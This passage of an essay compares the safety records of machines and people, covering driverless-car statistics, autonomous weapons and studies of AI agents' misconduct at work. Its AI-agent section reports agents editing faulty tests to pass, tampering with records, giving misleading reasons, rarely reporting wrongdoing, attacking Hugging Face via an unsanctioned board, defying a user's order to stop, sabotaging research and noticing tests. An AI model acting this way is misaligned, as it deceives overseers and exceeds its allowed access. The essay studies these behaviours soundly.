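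- **Complete records of violations and deaths**, which don't exist. Soldiers often don't report one another, and investigators visited one site for the 1,311 casualty assessments that the New York Times obtained.

Governments already estimate how far people drive, so the figure missing from comparisons with autonomous cars is usually the machines' mileage. Comparisons between soldiers and robots lack data on the soldiers, which an army could start to collect before it bought any robots. After each house search, soldiers would record whether they came under fire, whether they fired back and how many civilians were present. Investigators from outside the unit would then interview residents at a random sample of the houses, including houses where the soldiers had reported no harm.

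## How much evidence a claim of "safer" needs

A comparison can match the roads, the years and the events and still be too small to prove anything. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets its cars use have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. Americans kill someone on the road only about once every 91 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet covers 10 million miles. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, so a fleet that had 19 would almost certainly be safer. But human drivers would also cover that distance without killing anyone about nine times in ten, so a fleet with no deaths would be very weak evidence that it kills fewer people.

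The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how many events there are to count. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, whatever the event is. At 2013 American rates, observing that many events would take 51 million miles of driving for reported crashes, 125 million for reported injuries, and 8.8 billion for deaths.

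### The rule of three

A fleet with no deaths at all still provides some evidence, and a short calculation shows how much. Let r be the true chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times, which for a small r is very close to e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

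e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 2.996, so r ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ n, at least one death would have occurred more than 95% of the time. So 3 ÷ n is the 95% upper limit on the rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate could be anywhere below that limit, including zero.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, so they concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

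The amount of evidence needed changes with the human death rate. The rates for 2021 and 2025 come from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), and the latest rate comes from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026).

| Period | US deaths per 100 million miles | Miles without a death needed (millions) |
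|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.09 | 275 |
| 2021 | 1.38 | 217 |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 273 |
| First half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 |

Driving 250 million miles without a death would have been enough to show that a fleet had a lower death rate than human drivers in 2021, but not in 2025. The 2025 figure is better to use for now because the death rate is usually lower in the first half of the year.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% for vehicle components, which would reduce the requirement to 63 million miles. But a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass the test half the time.

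### Waymo's record on deaths

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance the rule of three requires. But the rule applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports up to December 2024. Waymo had driven 50 million miles by then, so the upper limit on its death rate was 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. The following month, a driver going about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man.

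There seems to be no official total of Waymo's fatal crashes, but Waymo's figures give a rough upper limit. They imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58, so the number of fatal crashes up to June 2026 was probably between one and three. It could be higher, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. In August a man died in Dallas after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

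Each fatal crash raises the upper limit. The 3 in the earlier calculation becomes 4.74 after one crash, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to get below 1.10 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 273 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 431 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 572 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 705 |

Waymo's record is therefore compatible with a death rate well above or far below the human rate. If people had driven the same miles at the average death rates of the states where Waymo operates, about 3.4 people would have died. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistical test of deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

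The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo. The national rate counts deaths, while Waymo's record counts its cars' involvement in fatal crashes. This is like comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. Even a perfect driver would be in some fatal crashes caused by other people. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes seven crashes in which another vehicle hit a moving Waymo from behind. In five of them the Waymo was going less than 3 mph.

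The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, even though it comes from the same three or so crashes. Human drivers would have had 58 such crashes. The autonomous cars had three, which puts the upper limit at 7.75, so the true reduction is very probably at least 87%. A car that avoids so many serious crashes probably avoids deaths too, unless its remaining serious crashes are unusually deadly, which three crashes are too few to rule out.

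### Small improvements take much longer to prove

The rule of three gives a minimum. To show that a machine is better by a modest amount, a regulator has to limit two mistakes: approving a machine that is no better than people, and rejecting one that is. Kalra and Paddock allow a 5% chance of wrongly approving and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting. If R is the true rate ratio, their formula comes to

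events people would have had over the same exposure = 6.2 × R ÷ (1 − R)²

For a machine that is 20% safer, R is 0.8 and the claim needs about 124 events as evidence. If the events are deaths, that takes 11 billion miles. Waymo had reported 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, and its cars drove 50.7 million in the next three months. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than fifty years. If the events are injury crashes, only 33 million miles are needed, which Waymo's cars cover in about two months.

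### Software updates

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. This is reasonable for describing the cars' record so far, but a passenger today rides with the latest version, which has driven only some of those miles.

If a single version had driven all 50.7 million miles from April to June without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be 5.9 per 100 million miles, again more than five times the human rate. No version is likely to stay in use long enough for us to prove anything about deaths from its own miles alone.

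Older miles are still some evidence about a new version, since it presumably shares much of its software with the previous one. An analyst who counted each mile before April as half a mile would have 161 million miles of evidence instead of 271 million. The discount is a judgement, though, and a faulty update could make the whole earlier record irrelevant.

### Faults that every car shares

The rule of three assumes that events are independent. This is roughly true for human drivers, because when a tired driver misjudges a junction in Phoenix, a driver in Austin is no more likely to do the same. But driverless cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, possibly on the same day.

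*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses, and that further incidents followed. Shared software should be an advantage because one correction can repair every car, but the correction has to work. The same article describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data, so a fault that made many cars block roads at once could lead to deaths without affecting Waymo's crash rate.

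A clean record is weak evidence against rare disasters caused by a shared failure. Suppose a fleet has a 2% chance each year of a failure that kills 200 people. That averages four deaths a year, but the fleet would still have about an 82% chance of going ten years without any. Driving billions of miles in those ten years would not add much evidence, because what matters is how many separate chances there were for a shared failure. If each software release is one chance, 20 releases without a disaster show only that the risk per release is probably below about 15% (3 ÷ 20).

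### New places and conditions

Miles driven in one place are also weaker evidence about safety in another. Waymo's cities get almost no snow, so its 271.3 million miles are almost no evidence about driving in a blizzard. In Atlanta, its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles by June. Even with no deaths there, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate in the city would be about 34 times Georgia's death rate.

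Insurers face this problem when a company enters a new city. Jang proposes a model that combines a city's own crash record with evidence from other cities. In the study's four cities, the model gave the local record a weight of 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from the wider pool. The model can also give more weight to similar cities, but Jang calculates that detecting whether this improves the predictions would take about twelve cities.

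### How many encounters a weapon would need

For an armed robot, the exposure would be the number of encounters with noncombatants, meaning occasions when the robot could have shot one. Soldiers' rate of killing noncombatants per encounter is unknown, so the two rates here are assumptions. The higher, 1 killing per 10,000 encounters, is for badly led troops in heavy fighting, and the lower, 1 per million, is for disciplined troops on quiet patrols. The times in brackets are for 100 robots that each meet 50 noncombatants a day.

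| What the robots' true record is | Killings soldiers would have committed | Encounters needed at 1 per 10,000 | Encounters needed at 1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlawful killings | 3 | 30,000 (6 days) | 3 million (20 months) |
| Half the soldiers' rate | 19.4 | 194,000 (6 weeks) | 19.4 million (11 years) |
| 20% below the soldiers' rate | 124 | 1.24 million (8 months) | 124 million (68 years) |

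The top row uses the rule of three and the bottom row uses Kalra and Paddock's formula. The middle row uses exact probabilities because that formula is unreliable for small counts. If soldiers would have committed 19.4 killings on average, robots with the same rate would have a 5% chance of committing 12 or fewer. Robots with half that rate would commit 12 or fewer about 82% of the time.

Researchers could show fairly quickly that robots are better than very bad troops, but showing that they are slightly better than good troops would be close to impossible. A trial large enough to prove a 20% improvement would also involve about 99 unlawful killings by the robots.

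Even these figures are too low, because they assume that every unlawful killing by a robot is recognised as one. If investigators recognise only 30%, the top row rises to 100,000 and 10 million encounters. The figures also treat killings as separate events, but Marines killed 24 people at Haditha in one day, and a fault in the robots' software could produce a similar cluster. Finally, the calculation assumes that the soldiers' rate is known, but an army would have to measure that too, which would take many more encounters.

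### Whether simulation could stand in

Simulation can produce rare events much faster than real roads do. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic at a University of Michigan test site. They made the surrounding drivers behave dangerously more often than real ones do, then reduced the weight of each crash to compensate. For example, if simulated drivers cut in 1,000 times as often as real drivers, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

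Without the added danger, the simulated traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. A test of Autoware.Universe, a free driving system, gave an estimate of about 3,000 crashes per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed previously unknown faults, including unexpected stops at roundabouts.

A very unsafe system is easy to detect. Proving in simulation that a good system is safer than people is harder, because the simulation must include the rare situations that cause the system's remaining crashes. Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would prevent some deaths that people cause. But the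 simulations can't show whether it would cause new kinds of fatal crash, because all the test cases came from human driving.

A simulation of war would be even less reliable. To weight the results correctly, its designers would need to know how often civilians run towards a checkpoint or carry something that looks like a rifle, and no army seems to have counted these cases. Enemies would also change their behaviour once they learned how the weapon selected targets. Simulation could cheaply rule out a bad weapon, but it couldn't prove that a promising one was better than soldiers.

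An army could learn more by sending unarmed robots out with patrols and recording when each one would have fired. Investigators would then find out who the supposed targets were. The robots could gather data on thousands of encounters without killing anyone, though people may behave differently around a robot they know can't shoot.

### Whether to deploy early or wait

If it takes billions of miles to prove that autonomous cars cause fewer deaths, someone has to decide whether to use them without that proof. Waymo cites a later RAND study that compared releasing cars only marginally safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. The study found that releasing the marginally safer cars earlier could prevent more harm.

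About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save about 366 lives a year, so a five-year delay would mean about 1,800 more deaths. But they would cause about 366 more deaths a year if they were instead 10% more dangerous. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it takes about 51 billion miles of driving to show that a car's death rate is 10% lower than that of human drivers. Supporters of early release are therefore relying on a small advantage that nobody can demonstrate beforehand.

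Supporters of early deployment reasonably reply that deployment produces the evidence. Autonomous cars doing a tenth of American driving would cover 51 billion miles in about eight weeks. If they were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 56 extra deaths in that time, far fewer than a long and unnecessary delay would cause.

That reply assumes that the cars fail independently and that a government could withdraw them quickly. A shared fault could kill many more than 56 people, and withdrawing the cars would be difficult once cities depended on them. Early failures can also delay the technology. Teoh and colleagues point out that Uber and Cruise each had a single crash that was enough to damage public confidence and shut down their driverless programmes. Some people also object morally to accepting a small margin, however many lives it saves.

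The case for waiting is strongest when the evidence awaited is about injuries, because it arrives much sooner than evidence about deaths. A company can start with a small fleet and expand only if injury crashes stay well below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock recommend something similar, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as evidence accumulates. A regulator that insisted on proof of fewer deaths would have kept Waymo's cars off the road until now, and by Waymo's estimate there would have been 841 more injury crashes.

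The argument for early release is much weaker for autonomous weapons. Armies have no duty to publish the weapons' encounters or mistakes, so deployment might produce little evidence that outsiders could check. There is also no established equivalent of the injury crash, a common and less serious event that would warn of unlawful killings. Arkin favors waiting and supports a moratorium.

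## AI agents compared with people at work

Evidence about AI agents is much easier to collect than evidence about fatal crashes or unlawful killings. An evaluator can give an agent a thousand office tasks that tempt it to misbehave in an afternoon, without hurting anyone. But evaluators usually lack data on how people behave in the same tasks.

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI agent would process invoices more safely than its current clerk. It would need to know how often each alters a record to hide a payment when they have a reason to. Most studies of misconduct by AI agents report only the agent's rate.

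### Studies without people

Two studies of AI agents give no comparable figures for people. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI participants to test whether cheating spreads among AI agents. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times on a cybersecurity challenge and found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope. In one case, an agent used fake online identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code.

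The lack of a human comparison group matters most when decent people might do the same thing as the agents. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), AI agents divided up work in a simulated company on behalf of four employees. Two of the employees privately refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because of repeated harassment and sexist comments. Their agents had instructions to keep private matters private, but another agent kept asking them for reasons. Of 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 107 (79%) gave a false or misleading reason, such as that the employee was better suited to the other task.

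We can't tell from the 79% figure whether the agents were less honest than people until someone puts human assistants through the same exercise. The figure sounds alarming because nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but a human assistant in the same position might well have claimed that Alice was busy that day.

### An experiment that included people

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) included a human group. Its 13 experiments involved more than 8,000 people and mostly used a die-roll task common in research on honesty. Participants see a die roll in private and earn one US cent for each point they report. Over ten rolls, an honest participant earns about 35 cents and one who always reports a six earns 60. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research has linked cheating in this task to fare-dodging and deceptive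 selling.

When people reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. Fewer were honest when they left the reporting to a machine:

- About 75% were honest when they had to specify what the machine should report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest when they chose example data to train it.
- About 15% were honest when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The researchers then compared human and AI agents directly. They asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both kinds of agent. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus by following the instructions. GPT-4 was the main AI agent. The researchers later repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross.

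People and AI agents both followed honest instructions in over 96% of cases. They differed when told to cheat as much as possible. The percentages below come from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

| Task | People who cheated fully as told | GPT-4 agents that did | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
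| Die roll | 42% | 93% | 2.2 |
| Tax | 26% | 61% | 2.3 |

Wording doesn't explain the gap, because it remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other.

These ratios measure how often agents obey a dishonest person, not how often they cheat unprompted. About 15% of the people who wrote die-roll instructions said they had asked for full cheating. With human agents, about 6% of all instructions would have led to full cheating (15% × 42%), compared with about 14% with GPT-4. Replacing the human agents with GPT-4 would have more than doubled full cheating without making anyone's intentions worse.

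The experiment is only a rough guide to real workplaces, because participants could not lose a job or go to prison. A clerk told to write a false invoice might obey more often than the participants did, to keep the job, or less often, for fear of the police. Employers also choose whom to hire. In a further study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

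### Safeguards and newer models

The researchers also wrote three messages to try to get the AI agents to refuse: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. They placed each one either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model, or at the end of the user's instructions.

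The flat prohibition at the end of the user's instructions worked best. It cut the odds of full compliance with requests to cheat by about 99% in the die-roll task and 94% in the tax task. But it named the exact form of cheating, so a company would have to foresee every fraud and write a prohibition for each. The general messages would be easier to use but were less effective.

GPT-4 was also easier to restrain than the three other models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. All four are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models and a human group.

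*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest newer test. An AI agent works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000. Marcus asks the agent to write to investors and later to tidy up the file that lists the payment. The paper reports 20 runs for each of 13 models. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

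Some current models may therefore resist dishonest instructions better than the people in the tax task, 26% of whom complied. The comparison is not fair, though, because hiding a payment from investors is a different act from underdeclaring a few cents of income. By the rule of three, a model that never tampered in only 20 runs could also still do so about 15% of the time. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results because they had searched for scenarios that made particular models fail. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

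### Working beside a cheat

Current models differed widely on a single task in a November 2026 experiment. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams of three. Each agent had to write a short program that would pass five automatic tests, but one test was wrong. For example, one faulty test required a program that identifies leap years to count 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't. An honest agent had to leave the faulty test failing. The researchers counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code that gave the wrong answer only in the case the faulty test checked.

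Each team also had a fourth member whose messages the researchers scripted. They randomly chose whether this member posted that it had cheated and that everyone did, posted that it had left the test failing and explained why, or posted nothing. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | Silent colleague | Honest colleague | Cheating colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
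| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 45 | 98 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78 | 73 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 73 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All seven | 63 | 56 | 66 |

The colleague's message had a modest effect overall, mainly because several models either always cheated or never did. It influenced DeepSeek the most. GPT-5.6 Sol agents usually wrote the expected wrong answer into their code before the colleague posted anything, and none of them opened the message.

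No people did these tasks. The researchers explain their design by describing four students at a table who find a mistake in an answer key, so a human version would be easy to imagine and probably cheap to run. It could also show whether "cheating" is a fair name for what the agents did. The agents were told not to change the tests and that the task was accepted when every test passed, but they were not told to avoid writing code around a faulty test. A human contractor might reasonably take those instructions as an order to make the tests pass.

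### Why "AI agents" have no single rate

The 63% average for agents with a silent colleague depends largely on the choice of models. It would have been 26% with only the two Claude models and DeepSeek, and 94% with only GPT, Gemini and Kimi.

The large number of agents doesn't solve this. Sixty copies of one model share its faults, as driverless cars running the same software do. They are more like one employee on sixty days than sixty employees. For a claim about AI agents in general, the 1,260 agents amount to a sample of seven models.

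Even a single model's cheating rate can vary widely with its circumstances. In Vaid's experiments, which did forbid the cheat, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone, but 94% did after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. When one sentence in the instructions told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who didn't get that sentence. Warnings reduced cheating. When agents could see one cheat, 61 of 80 cheated, but only 12 did after an honest teammate's warning and 2 after a second warning.

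The ranking of models also changes between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments either. But in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, the older Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cheating rate of the seven agents, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. The version and the task both differ, so it isn't clear which explains the change. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of task, found that the results also depend on how evaluators frame the task and which tools they allow.

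Asking a model what it would do doesn't reliably show how it will act. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 200 written dilemmas about shortcuts and then a set of impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in the dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of the tasks.

### The Hugging Face incident

An employee who never cheats but says nothing when others do is only partly safe, so evaluations should separately measure whether agents report misconduct. The largest known case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the system that scored them.

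*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI's offices by researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

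The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of those that used the board joined, as did over 90% of the 533 that were active on it while the attack was growing. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and less than 4% of them joined, presumably because most never found the board. The 90% figure is the best guide to what these agents did when they had the opportunity. It may be a poor guide to how agents that book meetings would behave, because the agents in this case already had hacking assignments.

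Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators describe one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but otherwise continued. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended, so they may have missed other refusals.

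No agent alerted a person. In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered doing so, less than 0.5%. Some of these wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. Others raised the matter on the message board, where the attackers were. The search relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found the search agents' work often unreliable and couldn't rule out that these agents had misled the investigators.

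The soldiers in Iraq are not a fair comparison for this. Over 40% of them said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing a civilian, but they were stating an intention, and they had superiors they could go to. A fair test would give people and agents the same evidence of wrongdoing and the same obvious place to report it.

### Reporting colleagues and employers

In the peer-influence test, each agent wrote a final report to its user, where it could disclose a colleague's cheating. When the scripted colleague admitted cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in 93% of its reports and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87%. No other model did so in more than 20%. Telling agents that a human auditor read the team's chat made little difference.

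Across all the models, about 30% of the 420 agents reported the colleague. Only 332 had read the admission, and about 38% of those made a report. None of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents reported the colleague, because none had read the admission. Counting them as witnesses who stayed silent would confuse inattention with unwillingness to report.

Agents also often failed to report their own cheating. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, three models cheated 264 times and clearly explained the problem to the user in 72 of those cases, or 27%. An employer who counted only the cases these agents disclosed would record about a quarter of the actual cheating.

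More reporting isn't always better. In some of Lynch and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 discovered that Marcus was misleading investors and acted against him. In one, it sent facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure, then warned the investors after he had told it to stop. People might see a human assistant who did this as an admirable whistleblower. In its published rules at the time, OpenAI told its models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and Anthropic's rules favour raising concerns or declining to continue. One reason for caution is that the agent may be wrong about its user's guilt.

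The same act could therefore count in a person's favour and against an agent. Before comparing how often people and agents make reports, an analyst has to decide which reports are desirable, and to whom.

### What a fair human baseline needs

Even in tests of ability, where human baselines are more common, evaluators often leave out details needed to make the baselines useful. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 tests of how well AI models understand images. Human scores were available for 47, but only one stated a time limit for the people taking the test. Under the *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard, developers should describe the resources people had during the test and any differences from the AI's version. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and give another reference point, such as experts' judgement.

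When researchers compare misconduct, the human baseline should come from people who do the same job as the AI agent. Members of the public reporting die rolls are a reasonable baseline for honesty in general, but not for the honesty of accountants, who have professional rules to follow and licences to lose. The people and the AI agents should get the same instructions and tools, and the same chance to ask a question or refuse. Pay is harder to match, because a person who refuses may lose a bonus, while an AI agent has no wages. Researchers can at least report how the human result changes with the size of the bonus.

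The test should also last long enough to show how behaviour changes over time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared models with people in a game where each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do. By the last round none did, because people tend to give less over time and most of the models gave more. A one-round test would have missed this difference. Likewise, an agent that behaves like a new employee on its first day might not do so after a month.

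One further problem with comparing misconduct is that people fear punishment. Researchers can't ethically tempt accountants into real fraud, so their experiments usually involve small sums and no risk of dismissal. Such experiments are a good way to study honesty without deterrence, but an employer wants to know what staff do when they could lose their jobs. The human baseline should include that fear if the comparison is meant to predict what happens at work.

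A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is a second problem. In a different scenario, Lynch and colleagues gave agents a chance to sabotage a research project. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These are too few runs to show whether suspicion changed its behaviour, and a model can also suspect a test without writing that it does. People in experiments also know they are being studied, but there is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out.

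The grader can also distort the results, and for AI agents the grader is often another AI. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when told that developers would use the label "non-compliant" to train such refusals away, compared with 17% when told that the opposite label would have that effect. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty avoided this risk for their main result by using ordinary software to check whether each agent had cheated.

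### Records of workplace fraud

An analyst could use records of real workplace fraud instead of experiments on people. These records reflect how people behave in their actual jobs, where fear of punishment can influence them. But they undercount fraud, since careful fraud may never be discovered, and a company that does discover it may quietly dismiss the employee to avoid embarrassment.

Invented figures can show what such a baseline would involve. Suppose companies record 2 frauds a year for every 1,000 employees, and that this is a quarter of the true number, so the true rate is 8 per 1,000. If each employee handles 2,000 transactions a year, that is 8 frauds in 2 million transactions, or 4 per million. By the rule of three, an agent would have to handle 750,000 transactions without a fraud to show that its rate was no higher.

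Comparing that rate with the results of a test like Marcus's would be badly misleading, because every run of the test contains a temptation and most invoices don't. Suppose one transaction in 10,000 gives the employee a real opportunity and motive to cheat. Then 4 frauds per million transactions is 4 per 100 temptations, or 4%, which is the rate to compare with GPT-5.5's 13 out of 20. Companies would need to estimate how often their employees face such temptations, which is as hard as estimating how often soldiers meet civilians.

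Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, so companies may also detect a larger share of an agent's frauds than of an employee's.

### People and agents working together

Many companies will have an employee and an agent work together, in which case the right comparison is between the pair and the employee alone. Radpour (2026) makes this case for laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. An AI model that spots fewer hazards than a researcher can still make the laboratory safer. If the researcher spots 80% of hazards, the model spots 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3), compared with 20% for the researcher alone.

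The argument depends on the agent's mistakes being unrelated to the person's. That is plausible when an agent checks a tired clerk's invoices for errors, because the agent doesn't get tired at the same time. It is much less plausible for fraud, because a dishonest employee can tell the agent what to do. In the die-roll task, human agents provided a check on the person giving the orders by failing to cheat fully as instructed 58% of the time, compared with only 7% for GPT-4.

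## Whether doing better than humans is enough

Suppose a fair comparison shows that a machine does less harm than people. To conclude that using it is acceptable, someone still needs a moral premise, which advocates seldom state:

*If a machine causes less wrongful harm than the humans it replaces would have caused, using it is permissible.*

This is the sufficiency premise, which treats doing better than humans as enough. Wrongful harm means harm to people who have a right not to suffer it, such as pedestrians or noncombatants. Arkin relies on something like this premise when he concludes that a robot that would save noncombatants is worth building. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, goes further, arguing that states would have a duty to deploy autonomous weapons that merely matched the average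 record of human-operated drones in obeying the laws of war, partly because fewer people would then suffer the psychological harm and guilt of killing.

### Two civilians instead of three

Sparrow argues that doing better than humans is not enough for deliberate or negligent attacks on noncombatants. Someone who kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't justify it by pointing out that others typically kill three. In his view, the standard is perfection because an innocent life is at stake. Armies seldom meet that standard, but it is reasonable to expect it of soldiers because any soldier could refrain from targeting civilians.

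A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would reply that this example changes the question, because the government is choosing between two forces. In a war that kills 1,000 combatants, the two rates mean 200 and 300 civilian deaths, so if the government rejects the better force, another 100 civilians die. Sparrow accepts this reasoning if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters, but he considers that a controversial assumption about the ethics of war.

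His example is more persuasive about the soldier than about the government. Commanders who send human troops also know that some of those troops will commit violations. If a government could deploy only forces it expected to commit none, it couldn't send human soldiers either.

The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without relying on consequentialism. They argue that every engineered system has a "tolerance level", which is how reliable it morally has to be. Engineers needn't build a bridge to survive a flood expected once in 300 years if the money would do more good elsewhere. If such a flood destroys the bridge, nobody is to blame. On this view, it could be permissible to use a robot that attacked, say, one noncombatant for every 100 combatants.

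Sparrow himself takes a similar view of cars. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) write that a driverless car needn't avoid every collision to be ethical. He can hold cars and weapons to different standards because a crash is an accident, while a weapon is meant to kill whoever it selects. But many of a weapon's errors would be mistakes about who someone was, which are closer to crashes than to murder. Perfection is the right standard for a robot that someone might order to shoot prisoners, but it seems too strict for one that occasionally mistakes a pipe for a rifle, if its makers and users have taken every reasonable precaution.

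Sparrow has another objection, which would apply however much safer than humans the robots were. He argues that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin, which is disrespectful even to lawful targets. Simpson and Müller expect people to stop feeling this way as robots become familiar, and point out that people no longer consider artillery a disrespectful way to kill. Sparrow concedes that respect depends partly on convention, but thinks people's present revulsion is enough to justify a ban.

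### When everyone's risk falls

Contractualists hold that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects, so adding up benefits across people isn't enough. Ex ante contractualists judge a policy by what each person could expect from it beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* criticises this view and argues that contractualists should judge risks by their outcomes instead.

The ex ante version offers a simple defence of driverless cars. Suppose everyone in a city has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of dying in traffic, and driverless cars would halve that risk. Everyone has a reason to accept the cars, including the people the cars will kill, since nobody knows in advance who they will be. Most residents also use the roads, so they share the other benefits.

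War seems different because if one country sends robots into another, its soldiers are safer, but the other country's civilians face a new danger that they never agreed to and seem to gain nothing from. Simpson and Müller compare these civilians to the animals who have to walk in a *Wind in the Willows* world where only Toads have cars.

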